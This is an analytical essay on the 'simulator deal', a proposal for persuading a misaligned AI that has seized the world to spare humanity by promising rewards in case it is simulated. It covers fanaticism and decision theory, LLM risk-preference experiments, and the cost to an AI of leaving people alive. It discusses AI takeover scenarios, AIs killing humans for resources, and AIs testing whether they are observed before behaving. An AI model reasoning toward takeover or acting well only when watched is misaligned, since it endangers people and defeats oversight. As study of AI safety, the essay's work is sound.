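# Would a fanatical AI's other wagers crowd out a deal to spare humanity?

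## The simulator deal and the question to be judged

The simulator deal is a proposal for how an artificial intelligence (AI) that has seized control of the world might be led to spare humanity. Whoever may be simulating the AI promises to reward it outside the simulation if it spares the humans inside. An AI that cannot tell whether its world is a simulation then has a selfish reason to spare people, even if it cares nothing for them. Writers on AI safety have proposed versions of this since 2007, and critics have disputed whether any such promise could influence a superhuman agent. Another difficulty has received less attention. An agent that takes seriously small chances of enormous rewards will find many such rewards to consider, and the one for sparing a single planet may look small beside them.

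The simulator deal is meant for a case in which people build an AI whose goals differ from theirs, and it grows powerful enough to take over without anyone being able to stop it. The usual example is a paperclip maximiser, an AI that values only having as many paperclips as possible. Paperclips stand in for any goal to which human lives are irrelevant. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, argues that such an AI would kill people out of indifference, even if it didn't hate them. It would harvest living things whenever they held more energy than harvesting them takes, and if it consumed the sun, everyone would die anyway. The deal is meant to give the AI something to lose by killing people.

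### The ideas behind the deal

Most of the argument uses expected utility. For each action, an agent multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total. By this rule, a one-in-ten chance of fifty paperclips is worth the same as five paperclips for certain.

A simulation here is a world that somebody runs, usually on a computer, and that its inhabitants may take for the real one. Base reality is the world that is not a simulation. If a later civilisation runs many simulations of an AI that has just conquered Earth, most AIs that find themselves in that position are in simulations. An AI in that position with no other evidence should then think that it is probably in a simulation too.

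Counting copies this way breaks down if the universe is infinite, since there may be infinitely many on both sides. Writers therefore use measure, a weight given to each world or copy, instead of a count. Measure also matters in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which quantum events split the world into branches of unequal weight. A branch that requires a long run of unlikely outcomes has very little measure.

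Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate, each acting on its prediction of what the other does. *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) explains it with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, though both would be better off if they both cooperated. The players are in separate rooms and cannot talk, but each has a perfect simulation of the other's brain. If each can see that the other would agree to cooperate and would keep the agreement, they don't need to exchange messages.

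### The terms

David Matolcsi, who writes on AI safety, proposed the deal in September 2024 as a plan for a human civilisation that has built a safe superintelligence and settled a large part of the universe. The civilisation would spend a small fraction of its resources on simulating societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations would have to be good enough to fool an AI that is just clever enough to take over its world but does not yet have far more intelligent successors. If computers were not good enough for this, the civilisation could use physical planets under a false sky, let life evolve there, and watch through tiny robots.

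When an AI takes over in one of these worlds, the simulators check whether it stabilises the situation, prevents anyone from building another dangerous AI, and otherwise leaves people unharmed. The AI must then alter its own code so that it will never harm humans and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, intervening only to stop them from wiping themselves out. Once it has done this, it may conquer everything else. If it complies, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe, on condition that it does not torture sentient beings there. If it harms the humans, the simulators stop it, and the best it can expect is a server to run on.

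The timing of the commitment is essential. The AI must bind itself before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, and an attempt to test the matter first counts as a breach. Without this condition an AI could investigate, behave well only where somebody was watching, and kill the people in base reality, who are the ones the plan is for. (The same condition sets the deal against any wager that depends on probing or escaping a simulation.)

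For an AI that values planets in proportion to their number, sparing humanity gains it ten planets if it is in a simulation whose makers will reward it, and loses it one planet otherwise. If the AI gives the first case probability *p*, sparing humanity is worthwhile when 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, i.e. when *p* is above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. Matolcsi chose ten only for illustration. He proposes that the simulators set both the reward and the number of simulations so that the offer stays attractive even to an AI that thinks humans rarely succeed. The calculation also assumes that the AI gives up only one planet by sparing humanity, which is doubtful, since keeping Earth habitable may slow the AI's expansion.

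He also proposed a rough scale of rewards, which would shrink in proportion to the number of people the AI killed during the takeover. An AI that left some human population alive and free would still get two planets, and one that improved the Earth in ways its inhabitants did not mind would get ten more. He first hoped to get much more from an AI with limited wants, such as one that cares only about its own survival. Perhaps it would hand over the whole world to a successor that shares human values. Commenters objected that other simulators could make offers to the same AI, which would lead it to raise its demands, and he agreed that this part of the plan would probably fail. Competition between offers was therefore a problem for the deal before anyone asked about infinite prizes.

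Matolcsi regards the deal as a more concrete form of acausal trade. Humans who succeed give up planets they could have used, and in return an AI spares humans who failed in some other world. He concedes that a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of welfare, would call this a bad bargain because it gives away several planets to save one. The people who would accept it are those who care more that their friends and families might die than about losing a few distant planets.

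### Earlier versions

Rolf Nelson made the first known proposal of this kind on an internet message board in 2007. Its aim, quoted in Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), was to deter a rogue AI by "casting doubt into its mind" about whether its observations were real. Nelson publicly promised that if people ever built a friendly AI, it would copy the rogue AIs that might have arisen instead, test each copy in a simulation, and switch off any that destroyed humanity. He also promised that in 2050 he would ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best in 2007, and then act as if he had made that one. Turchin points out that a rogue AI might doubt that anyone would build a friendly AI, that Nelson would ever have access to it, or that it could model the rogue AI.

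Nelson's proposal relied on the AI's fear of being switched off, whereas Matolcsi's relies mainly on offering it a reward. The difference matters because many decision theorists think a sophisticated agent should refuse to give in to threats, since an agent known to yield will attract more of them. In the period between the two proposals, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* briefly discussed what he calls anthropic capture, in which an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation adjusts its conduct to what the simulators might want.

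Soares rejected the whole family of ideas in 2022. He mainly disputed the belief that AIs with an advanced decision theory would be kind to one another and to us. He argued that a paperclip maximiser cooperates when cooperation yields more paperclips, and otherwise does not. He also saw no particular reason for simulators to reward an AI for kindness to humans rather than for pursuing its own goals efficiently or making corkscrews.

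He also argued against a version in which humans ask a paperclip maximiser for half the universe and promise to simulate it later and reward it out of that half. If the AI refuses, it has a whole universe of paperclips. If it agrees and the humans give it one per cent of the universe, it has only 51 per cent. Matolcsi accepts this calculation, but his deal asks for a single planet, and the reward comes from other worlds, in which humans kept control.

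### What Soares conceded in 2024

Soares and Matolcsi debated the deal after Matolcsi published his version of it. Soares granted early on that humans could in principle offer something of value. If humans survive in one hundredth of reality and use a millionth of their resources for such deals, their offer amounts to one part in a hundred million of a universe. An AI that can preserve humanity using less than that would gain from the deal. Soares questioned how large a share of reality humans would survive in, and whether anyone else would offer the AI more.

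On the first point, Soares distinguished a person's uncertainty from the measure of the branches in which things go well. Someone may give humanity a 20 per cent chance because they do not know how hard the problem is, even if nearly all branches from the present moment end the same way. If victory required 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, the survivors would have roughly one part in 38 billion trillion of the measure, and could hardly buy the losers a single star with everything they owned. Matolcsi replied that the payers need not have branched off so recently, as long as their civilisation is similar enough to ours that a proposal made here is evidence of a proposal made there. He also thought the figure absurdly low for branches that split off within the last few decades, when different weather or a different birth could have changed who worked on the problem. Soares allowed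 that the figure was much more plausible over years than over decades.

Another participant recast the deal as insurance, in which civilisations that do not yet know how competent they are agree that those that succeed will rescue those that fail. In Soares's restatement, each sets aside a millionth of its resources, one in a thousand succeeds, and distance, fees and competing bids reduce the amount by another factor of a thousand. That leaves a trillionth of a universe for each civilisation that failed. Soares answered that the failures might be closely correlated, so that all the members of the pool fail together, and that the insurance had to compete with many other uses of the same resources.

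They came closest to a decision on a more technical objection. Simulators do not know exactly which AIs arise in base reality, so they must guess, and Soares held that their guesses would be spread over so many possibilities that a real AI could be almost certain it was not one of them. Matolcsi answered that the AI does not know which AIs physics tends to produce either, so it cannot use the details of its own history to work out whether it is simulated. They agreed to bet $100 on the verdict of a panel of judges. While drafting the terms, Soares conceded two points. The first was that the simulators could avoid much of the guesswork by waiting until some species in their own region of space was about to launch a dangerous AI, and using that one. The second was that even if the simulators had to guess widely, misaligned AIs should accept the offer, provided that the simulations are convincing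 and the simulated AIs' values do not differ predictably from those of the real ones, because such AIs end up with more of reality between them if they all accept.

This is a substantial concession, because it drops the claim that a clever AI would see through any such deal. Soares still thinks the simulation adds little. Aliens who met the AI in open space could buy its stored copies of human minds for one star and add a second as a bonus, with the same result. He argues that describing the deal this way makes it easier to see that the buyers might act on whim as much as by contract, and that the future they gave us might be weird rather than nice. Matolcsi would run the simulations anyway, so that an AI that finds no friendly aliens within reach still has evidence that somebody makes these offers.

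It is also unclear whether the offer will exist. Wei Dai, a decision theorist, objected that people today cannot bind their far more powerful successors, who may lose interest once they are safe. Matolcsi compared his promise to a child's vow to spend a hundred-millionth of any future fortune on action figures, which the child might well keep as a rich adult because it would cost so little. He softened the commitment, agreeing that no one should promise specific actions before people understand how acausal trade might expose them to blackmail. An AI would have to discount the reward to account for this uncertainty.

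These replies leave one of Soares's doubts unanswered. The deal has to look better to the AI than the other deals open to it. Whether it does depends on how the AI measures the multiverse, whether there is a limit to how much it wants, and who else is offering it deals.

### Fanaticism and the three possible answers

That doubt is especially serious for an agent that is fanatical in the philosophical sense, meaning that it will give up any certain, modest gain for any nonzero chance, however small, of a large enough one. Suppose someone has £20 for the week's groceries and could spend it instead on a lottery ticket with one chance in a billion billion of winning. Most people would keep the grocery money whatever the prize, but a fanatical agent would buy the ticket if the prize were good enough.

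Turchin thinks such an agent should be the easiest to persuade. He holds that an AI surely has to preserve humans if it accepts reasoning like Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward for faith outweighs any finite loss. He considers two objections. The first is that an AI might ignore all tiny probabilities, and he answers that the chance of being in a simulation is not tiny, but likely above 0.5 and possibly above 0.99. The second is that opposite wagers cancel out, and he answers that they do not, because an AI can reverse a decision to spare humanity but cannot undo an extermination.

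Neither answer helps much if a fanatical agent has other wagers available. If the simulators are likely to exist and would give the AI ten planets, the deal offers a fairly probable and fairly modest gain, the kind a fanatical agent gives up. The freedom to decide later helps little if the other wager requires the Earth, or the time, now.

Proponents can make the promised reward larger. In *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, the reward for kindness may be "a googolplex times more paperclips" (a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros). The essay also replies to Soares by supposing that the simulators delete evidence of the outside world from mathematics and logic themselves, so that an AI could not trust even a proof that humans never win. Nobody has shown that such a simulation is possible. The bare possibility may be enough for a fanatical agent, but then the same must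 hold for every other prize of that size, whether or not it has anything to do with mercy.

A rival wager is any other low-probability, very-high-payoff bet that a fanatical agent might put ahead of the simulator deal. The question is what happens to the deal, and to the humans, when the agent can also take rival wagers. There are three possible answers.

- A rival wager crowds the deal out. The two need the same thing, for instance the matter of the Earth or the years it would take to work around its inhabitants, and the rival is worth more.
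- The rival leaves the deal untouched. It may be worth vastly more and still have no use for the Earth, in which case the AI can pursue it and collect on the deal too.
- The rival absorbs the deal. Sparing humans turns out to be part of the best way to win the larger prize, e.g. because whoever controls that prize also rewards mercy.

The size of a rival bet's prize does not settle whether the bet threatens humanity. Even a bet worth a googolplex of planets is no threat if killing humans would not improve the chance of winning it. A much smaller bet is dangerous if winning it requires using the Earth immediately.

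Little has been published on this exact comparison, so the answer has to draw on work about fanaticism, simulation and large worlds, most of which had other purposes. The first question is whether the AI is fanatical, since an AI that ignores tiny probabilities, or that puts an upper limit on the value of any outcome, may never face the problem. If it is fanatical, the deal and each rival wager have to be valued on the same scale, taking into account how much sparing humans would change the rival's chance of success. The next question is what the AI would have to do to pursue each rival, starting with wagers on infinite lifetimes and unlimited computation, then on a very large world, and then on escaping or influencing a simulation. Some of these wagers favor opposite actions and some have no defined expected value, so the AI also needs a way to choose when it can't compare expected values.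 The last question is whether the wager it chooses includes sparing the humans.

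## Checking whether the agent is fanatical

Whether an AI is fanatical depends on how it ranks gambles. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) gives an exact definition. Take any probability ε above zero, however small, and any finite value *v*. Fanaticism is the claim that some finite value *V* is large enough that a chance ε of *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than *v* for certain. Wilkinson has moral value in mind, but the definition works equally well for whatever an AI wants.

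One has to fix the probability and the sure gain before looking for a prize that would make the agent gamble. A fanatical agent may turn down a one-in-a-trillion chance of a thousand planets, but there must be some prize for which it would give up the sure gain at those odds. How much the agent already has doesn't matter, because the definition concerns differences in value and "nothing" is only a baseline. An AI that owns a galaxy can be as fanatical about its next gain as one that owns a single server.

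A paperclip maximiser that values every paperclip equally and maximises expected value is fanatical. Given a choice between a million paperclips for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of a larger number, it takes the chance if that number exceeds 10^18. Wilkinson aims to show that much weaker assumptions also lead to fanaticism, and that giving up expected value maximisation is therefore not enough to avoid it.

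His first argument, which he takes from Nick Beckstead, starts with a choice between saving one life for certain and saving 10^10 lives with probability 0.999999. Most people would accept a one-in-a-million chance of failure for ten billion lives. The next gamble raises the prize to a 1 followed by ten billion zeros and cuts the probability to 0.999999 squared, or about 0.999998. That looks like another good trade, and so does the one after it. After about 13.8 million such trades, the chance of saving anybody is below one in a million. If each option is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. With enough further steps, the probability falls below any positive ε.

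Besides transitivity, the argument needs a premise that Wilkinson calls Minimal Tradeoffs, which says that there is some fixed proportion by which one can always cut the probability of a prize and make up for it with a larger prize. The proportion can be tiny, but it has to be the same at every step. If the acceptable proportion kept shrinking, the probability might level off well above zero, and the chain would never reach the fanatical choice.

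Wilkinson admits that someone could deny this premise without much embarrassment, so he adds a second argument. Suppose an agent refuses every one-in-a-million gamble when the alternative is one planet for certain. If it would accept some such gamble when the sure gain is only a thousandth of a planet, then multiplying both prizes by a thousand makes it refuse, although the two choices have the same structure. If it would instead refuse however small the sure gain became, there must be two probabilities between one in a million and certainty, as close together as one likes, such that no prize at the lower probability is better than even a tiny prize at the higher. Wilkinson finds both results absurd. An agent with bounded utility accepts the first, and an agent that ignores small probabilities accepts the second.

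### The costs of each position

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) turn the step-by-step argument into a general result in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years that works with probability 0.999 squared, and so on. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is worth 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night.

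They show that any theory for ranking gambles must be reckless, be timid or break transitivity. Recklessness is almost exactly what Wilkinson means by fanaticism. A theory is timid if, at some point, a slight cut in the probability of a prize outweighs any finite increase in its size, however strictly one defines "slight". If a theory is not timid, some larger prize always makes it acceptable to swap a ticket for one with a slightly lower probability of winning, and enough swaps bring the probability as low as one likes. If the theory also respects transitivity, it ranks the last ticket above the first, which makes it reckless.

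Timidity seems less sensible in particular cases than it does in the abstract. Suppose a raffle has a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives, and a timid theory ranks this no lower than a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any number whatever. A first change to the raffle lets a winning ticket save 10,000 people, except that one time in a hundred the mechanism fails and the ticket saves only 999. A second change raises these numbers to 100,000 and lowers the number saved on failure to 998. Each change multiplies the likely result of winning by ten and saves one fewer person in the unlikely case of failure. After a thousand changes, the raffle offers a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1003 people and saves nobody if the mechanism fails. The theory ranks this gamble no higher than the original raffle, so it must reject at least one of the changes.

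Timid theories also make a choice depend on things it cannot affect. If value has a ceiling, the worth of helping people here depends on how near the world already is to that ceiling, which depends in turn on what happened long ago in remote galaxies. Timid theories are also extremely cautious near the ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss that gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If 10^10 years is already close to the best possible, a bounded agent won't accept one more second of misery on tails to increase the happy life on heads to 10^80 years.

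Recklessness has consequences that are at least as bad. A reckless agent prefers some gambles to every one of their possible results. Such a gamble can be modelled on the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each toss. A reckless agent also becomes obsessed with infinity. However small the chance of winning, some finite prize is large enough that the agent would take that chance over whatever it has for certain. An infinite prize is better still, so the agent prefers any chance of one to any certain finite gain. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that has reached the limits of technology and is nearly sure, correctly, that infinite value is impossible. If it were obsessed in this way, it would probably spend nearly everything it had on looking for a way to create infinite value, and keep looking as it grew more certain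 of failure. A reckless AI has a wager that competes with the deal to spare humanity if it gives any infinite prize a probability above zero.

They leave the third option, breaking transitivity, largely to others. Its practical danger is the money pump, a cycle of trades that the agent welcomes individually but that together leave it poorer. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve language models on menus of investments and found that their rankings were transitive or very nearly so. This is weak evidence about a future superintelligence, but it doesn't support the idea that AIs will escape the dilemma by having intransitive preferences.

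### What kind of agent to expect

These arguments concern how an agent ought to rank gambles, and an AI might not rank them that way. Jake, a philosophy student at Berkeley who studied the question in a research fellowship, argues that superintelligences will be fanatical because they will be instrumentally rational, and instrumentally rational agents are fanatical. A commenter replied that an AI need not share human distaste for the consequences of bounded utility, and that we can conclude only that it will either have bounded utility or be fanatical.

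The commenter seems to be right. An agent with bounded utility can maximise expected utility consistently, and it never values a gamble above every one of the gamble's possible outcomes. So even if pressure towards consistency shapes an advanced AI, it gives no special push towards fanaticism. Jake replies that any particular ceiling on utility looks arbitrary. That would matter to a philosopher looking for the true theory of value, but it has little force for a paperclip maximiser, whose goal is already arbitrary.

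Neither Wilkinson nor Beckstead and Thomas discuss simulations, so one has to infer from their arguments how each way of avoiding fanaticism would affect the simulator deal.

### Bounded utility

An agent has bounded utility if there is a level of satisfaction that no outcome can exceed. The hundredth galaxy may add less than the tenth, and the total stays below that level however many galaxies the agent gets. Diminishing returns alone don't make utility bounded, since a quantity can grow ever more slowly and still pass any limit. If utility is bounded, a one-in-a-trillion chance is never worth more than a trillionth of the best possible outcome.

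A ceiling on the AI's utility need not make the simulator deal unattractive, and may make it more attractive. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. If the past was good, the world is already near the ceiling, and a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. If the past was terrible, a benefit to a few people adds a good deal. A bounded agent may therefore choose the policy that helps only if the conspiracy theory is true, which Beckstead and Thomas present as a strange result. For an AI that has just taken over, the same reasoning favours sparing humanity. If the AI is in base reality, it will soon own so much that one more planet hardly matters to it, but if it is in a simulation, it owns nothing real and ten planets would be a large gain.

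This holds only if the AI cares about what it itself controls. If it cares about how many paperclips exist anywhere, and believes that other paperclip maximisers have already filled other regions of reality, it may think itself close to the ceiling in every case. The simulators' ten planets would then be worth almost nothing to it, and so would Earth. Beckstead and Thomas object in theory to this dependence on remote events, and here it would help decide whether the deal could sway the AI at all.

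The size of the bound on an AI's utility matters too. An AI that keeps gaining satisfaction from more planets, up to a googolplex of them, technically has bounded utility, but it would act like a fanatical agent when faced with almost any wager people have thought of.

### Ignoring small probabilities

An agent can also avoid fanaticism by treating very unlikely outcomes as if they could not happen. The philosopher Bradley Monton calls this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who recommended it in a letter of 1714. It matches how people behave, since few refuse to cross a road because of a one-in-a-billion risk.

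The simple form of the rule fails because the probability of an outcome depends on how finely one describes it. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of an even chance of ten happy years. Described as one outcome, its probability is well above any threshold. But one can also describe it as a huge number of slightly different decades, each with a probability below the threshold, and anyone following the rule would then ignore them all. The same problem would affect the simulator deal. An AI might think it quite likely that somebody is simulating it, yet give each particular simulator, with its own history and motives, a negligible chance. If it ignored each of these simulators, it would end up ignoring the deal.

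Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule with what they call tail discounting. This method sets aside the best and worst results of a gamble, up to the threshold probability at each end, and ranks gambles by the expected value of what remains, using the extremes only to break ties. Results of equal value are now grouped together, so all the simulators who would give ten planets count as one possibility. But the repaired rule still changes abruptly at the threshold. A prospect of creating 10^80 lives, with a probability a trillionth of a per cent below the threshold, ranks no higher than a prospect of creating one life with a probability just above it. And if the threshold is 0.00001, the agent will still give up any sure gain for a large enough prize with a probability of 0.000011, which is hardly less fanatical. A defender can answer that the threshold is vague, as the line between reasonable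 and unreasonable long shots also seems to be. Petra Kosonen also argues, in *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps*, that people who discount small probabilities can be exploited through a series of trades, and that this makes the view less plausible.

A probability threshold would eliminate most rival wagers. The original simulator deal would survive, because it requires a chance of receiving the reward above one in eleven, and nobody proposes a threshold nearly that high. But the deal could fail if simulators tried to make up for an AI's doubts by raising the reward. Suppose they offer a million planets, and the AI thinks it has one chance in 500,000 of getting them. Sparing humanity then has an expected value of two planets, compared with one for taking the Earth. With a threshold of one in 100,000, the AI ignores the offer and takes the Earth. Simulators facing such an AI would do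 better to run more simulations, which raises the probability. If the survivors had as little measure as Soares suggested they might, even this approach would fail.

### Penalties on large claims

The remaining proposal concerns what an agent believes. It is usually discussed using Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2007. A stranger asks for five dollars and claims to be able to help or harm an enormous number of people depending on the answer. However unlikely the claim is, the stranger can seemingly compensate by naming a larger number.

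The economist Robin Hanson suggested that a larger number of people at stake should also make the stranger's claim less likely. If one person decides the fate of a billion others, only about one person in a billion can be in that position, so anyone who seems to be in it should start with odds of about a billion to one against it being true. Yudkowsky later called this a leverage penalty. When the stranger doubles the number, the probability halves and the expected value stays the same.

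An agent that accepts the penalty may still be fanatical by Wilkinson's definition. It would take a one-in-a-trillion chance of a large enough prize if it believed it had one, but the penalty keeps it from believing that. The main objection is that, for a claim about a googolplex of people, no evidence a mind could take in would overcome the penalty, even if the stranger tore open the sky. Defenders can reply that hallucination or trickery would still be a likelier explanation. That is reasonable for a googolplex, but for an infinite prize the penalty would have to reduce the probability to exactly zero, which no evidence could raise.

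Another objection is especially strong for paperclip maximisers. Hanson's reasoning counts people who might have found themselves in the decider's position, but a paperclip isn't an observer and couldn't have found itself there. One can extend the penalty to anything a choice might affect, but then the penalty no longer follows from what an observer should expect to see.

If an AI accepted the penalty, the simulator deal would probably become more attractive. Ten planets is a modest prize, so it would incur only a modest penalty. The promise of a googolplex times more paperclips in *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* would lose its advantage over this smaller offer. An AI that seems about to decide the future of a galaxy also seems to have the kind of leverage the penalty applies to, so it should give more weight to the possibility that its apparent victory is a simulation.

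### An AI that is unsure of its own values

An AI might also be unsure which theory of value is correct, perhaps because its designers wanted it to be. Beckstead and Thomas show that this uncertainty can make it reckless. They assume that each theory it takes seriously ranks gambles by expected utility, that the AI does so too, and that whenever all the theories agree that one gamble is at least as good as another, the AI goes along with them. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the AI's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions:

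*u* = α₁*u*₁ + α₂*u*₂ + … + αₙ*u*ₙ

with every weight above zero. If one of the functions on the right has no ceiling, the sum has none either, however small the weight. An AI that is 99.9 per cent confident in a bounded theory would on these assumptions still behave fanatically when the prize is large enough.

One can escape by giving up an assumption. The AI might act only on the theory it finds most likely, a rule the philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have defended. Or it might not apply any single formula everywhere. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, treats decision theory as a tool that people can use where it works and set aside, without being irrational, where it leads to paradox. An AI trained on human writing might well treat it the same way, though one that rewrites itself to pursue its goals more systematically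 might not.

### Experiments with language models

No known experiment has offered language models a choice between a sure gain and a tiny chance of an astronomical prize while varying the size of the prize. The closest is *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which asked 28 models the most they would pay to play the St Petersburg game. In this game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the expected payoff, which is therefore infinite. People usually offer a few dollars to play.

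Most of the models made low offers too. With some randomness in their answers, 26 of the 28 named a finite sum, and the median was $10. With the randomness turned off, 25 did, and the median was $20. Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, which lowers the expected payoff to $21, and 26 of the models (25 with the randomness off) offered that amount or very close to it. Many of them were therefore willing to pay more for the limited game than for the unlimited one, even though the unlimited one always pays at least as much. When the models could calculate a finite expected value, they used it, and when the calculation gave infinity, most of them fell back on a number that sounded sensible. This fallback is hardly a stable ceiling on value, and an AI that trusted its calculations more might not use it.

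The most thorough recent study of ordinary gambles is *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), by Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. They offered models a choice between a sure amount and an even chance of a higher or lower one, and varied the sure amount to find where each model switched. For a gamble worth ten tokens on average, GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which is exactly risk-neutral on their scale. They suspect that newer models increasingly just compute the expected value.

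The pattern changed when the gambles were in dollars. The average value of the gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, and the two possible results were always half and one and a half times the average. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5 per cent of the average value for certainty at the lowest stakes and about 15 per cent at the highest. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10 to 24 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol from zero to about 8. Two smaller open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4 per cent of risk neutrality at all stakes. In another test, Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that their winnings would determine something real, such as how many processors they would get for later tasks. This changed the choices of eight of the nine models, nearly always making them more cautious.

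This growing caution may not mean that advanced models would refuse the wildest wagers. One reason for doubt is a classic experiment by Holt and Laury, cited in *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), in which people became more averse to risk when real payoffs grew, but not when hypothetical ones did. The models' dollars were hypothetical, and the models may have been imitating how people talk about large sums. That would be little evidence of how they would act when offered a prize they wanted.

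The larger problem is that utility curves can agree closely over the tested range and differ completely beyond it. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) fits many kinds of curve to models' choices, some with ceilings and some without. An agent whose utility levels off at the equivalent of a trillion dollars would give up only about $12.50, on average, to swap an even chance of $5 million or $15 million for a sure amount. The test changed the sure amount in steps of $250,000, so it could not distinguish this agent from one with no ceiling. Yet this agent would prefer a sure $2 million to a one-in-a-million chance of any sum, while the agent with no ceiling would take the gamble if the sum were large enough.

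Visible caution doesn't settle whether an agent is fanatical, and neither does its absence. An agent that values money by its logarithm, and considers only the money at stake, would give up 13 per cent of the average value in the same gamble. It is still fanatical, because its utility has no ceiling. An agent whose utility is minus one divided by the amount would give up 25 per cent, and it is not fanatical, because its utility can never rise above zero. The figures of 15 per cent for Opus 5 and 24 per cent for Sonnet 5 fall between the two. Neither curve really describes the models, since on both the percentage would be the same at $10 as at $10 million. But the calculation shows how cautious an agent can be and still be fanatical. If the logarithmic agent starts with a dollar, it will swap a sure $10 million for a one-in-a-million chance once the prize reaches about a 1 followed by seven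 million zeros, which is far smaller than a googolplex.

Testing an agent at even odds also doesn't show how it treats small probabilities. People often give unlikely events more weight than their probability warrants, a pattern described in prospect theory, and *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) finds that language models show similar patterns, which vary with the wording of the problem. An agent could be risk-neutral at even odds and still overvalue lottery tickets, or ignore them. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that choices involving a very low chance of an extreme result need separate study. Such a study would also have to determine whether a model refused an offer because it was averse to the risk or because it didn't believe the offer.

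Developers may be able to choose an AI's attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model towards preset levels of risk aversion and report that its choices matched the targets closely. The choices were between investments that differed in average return and variability, e.g. 5 per cent a year against 12 per cent with twice the spread, and the method assumed the general shape of the utility curve. A developer could therefore hit such a target exactly without learning whether the trained model's utility has an upper limit.

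## Pricing the deal and a rival wager on one scale

Comparing the simulator deal with a rival wager requires a single unit for both the prizes and what the AI gives up by sparing humanity. A convenient unit is everything an AI starting from Earth could ever reach. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), calls this region the affectable universe and estimates that it holds about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. A prize of ten universes is then ten times what the AI could get by conquering the whole region.

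### What it costs to leave people alive

An AI that spared the Earth would lose less than one part in 10^21 of what it can reach, because a planet is much smaller than a star. It would lose far more by delaying, because the accelerating expansion of space puts about three more galaxies out of reach each year. Ord calculates that this is one part in five billion of the affectable universe each year, or thousands of stars every second. An AI therefore loses more by starting a thousandth of a second late than by leaving the Earth alone for ever. The yearly proportion lost is much the same for spacecraft travelling at 2 per cent of the speed of light or faster.

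Sparing people could delay the AI's expansion, because the fastest way to expand might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, which would leave it uninhabitable. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, accepts that losing three galaxies for each year of delay is much more than the ten planets he first offered. He also considers that alien civilisations may be expanding towards us and would take some of the space the AI left unclaimed. He reasons that the nearest must be at least 100 million light years away, since if they were more common than that, one would already have conquered the Earth. He therefore estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of the space it could claim. This figure is rough because volume grows with the cube of distance. If aliens were closing in from every side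 at that distance, the AI would lose nearer three parts in 100 million.

Matolcsi would be surprised if keeping humanity alive delayed an AI by more than a year. Another participant in these debates guessed that the delay would be closer to a month, and that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Sparing humanity might not even add a delay, because a careful AI would want to be sure that its successors will share its goals before it launches probes that it can't call back, and it could build its factories on Mars while it worked on that.

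If an AI did care about the delay, Matolcsi proposes that the simulators find out how much it expected to lose and promise it much more. Promising one part in ten million for a loss of one part in 100 million would restore the ten-to-one ratio of his original offer. He thinks the survivors could spare this much. If they divided the universe equally among everyone now alive, 80 people could make up for a year's delay by giving up their entire shares.

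Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Matolcsi published his proposal, objected that the AI would lose more through the added risk to the takeover itself. In every extra year the AI spends working around people, somebody might build a second hostile AI, or something else might remove the first from power. He thought this risk made sparing humanity not worth it for the AI. Matolcsi granted that the takeover could be very violent, and that an AI would use weapons of mass destruction if they made it more likely to win, however much the simulators deducted for the deaths. But he did not see why hunting down everyone in Argentina would be an important step in the takeover.

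Neither of them put a number on this risk, but it is easy to convert into years of delay. Ord points out that a civilisation should be willing to wait a year to improve its chance of success by one part in five billion, because waiting loses only that fraction of the value at stake. He was arguing against haste, as he had in *The precipice* (2020), where he says that the relative loss is what matters. The same exchange rate also gives the AI a reason not to spare humanity. If doing so adds one chance in a million that the AI loses everything, that is as bad for it as 5,000 years of delay.

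The risk is also greatest when the deal has to be made, while the AI is new and people can still harm it. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, agrees that most of the expected loss from keeping people alive comes before the AI is very intelligent. But sparing people might not add to the risk, because people who expect to be killed will fight, and an AI that could credibly promise to spare them might meet less resistance.

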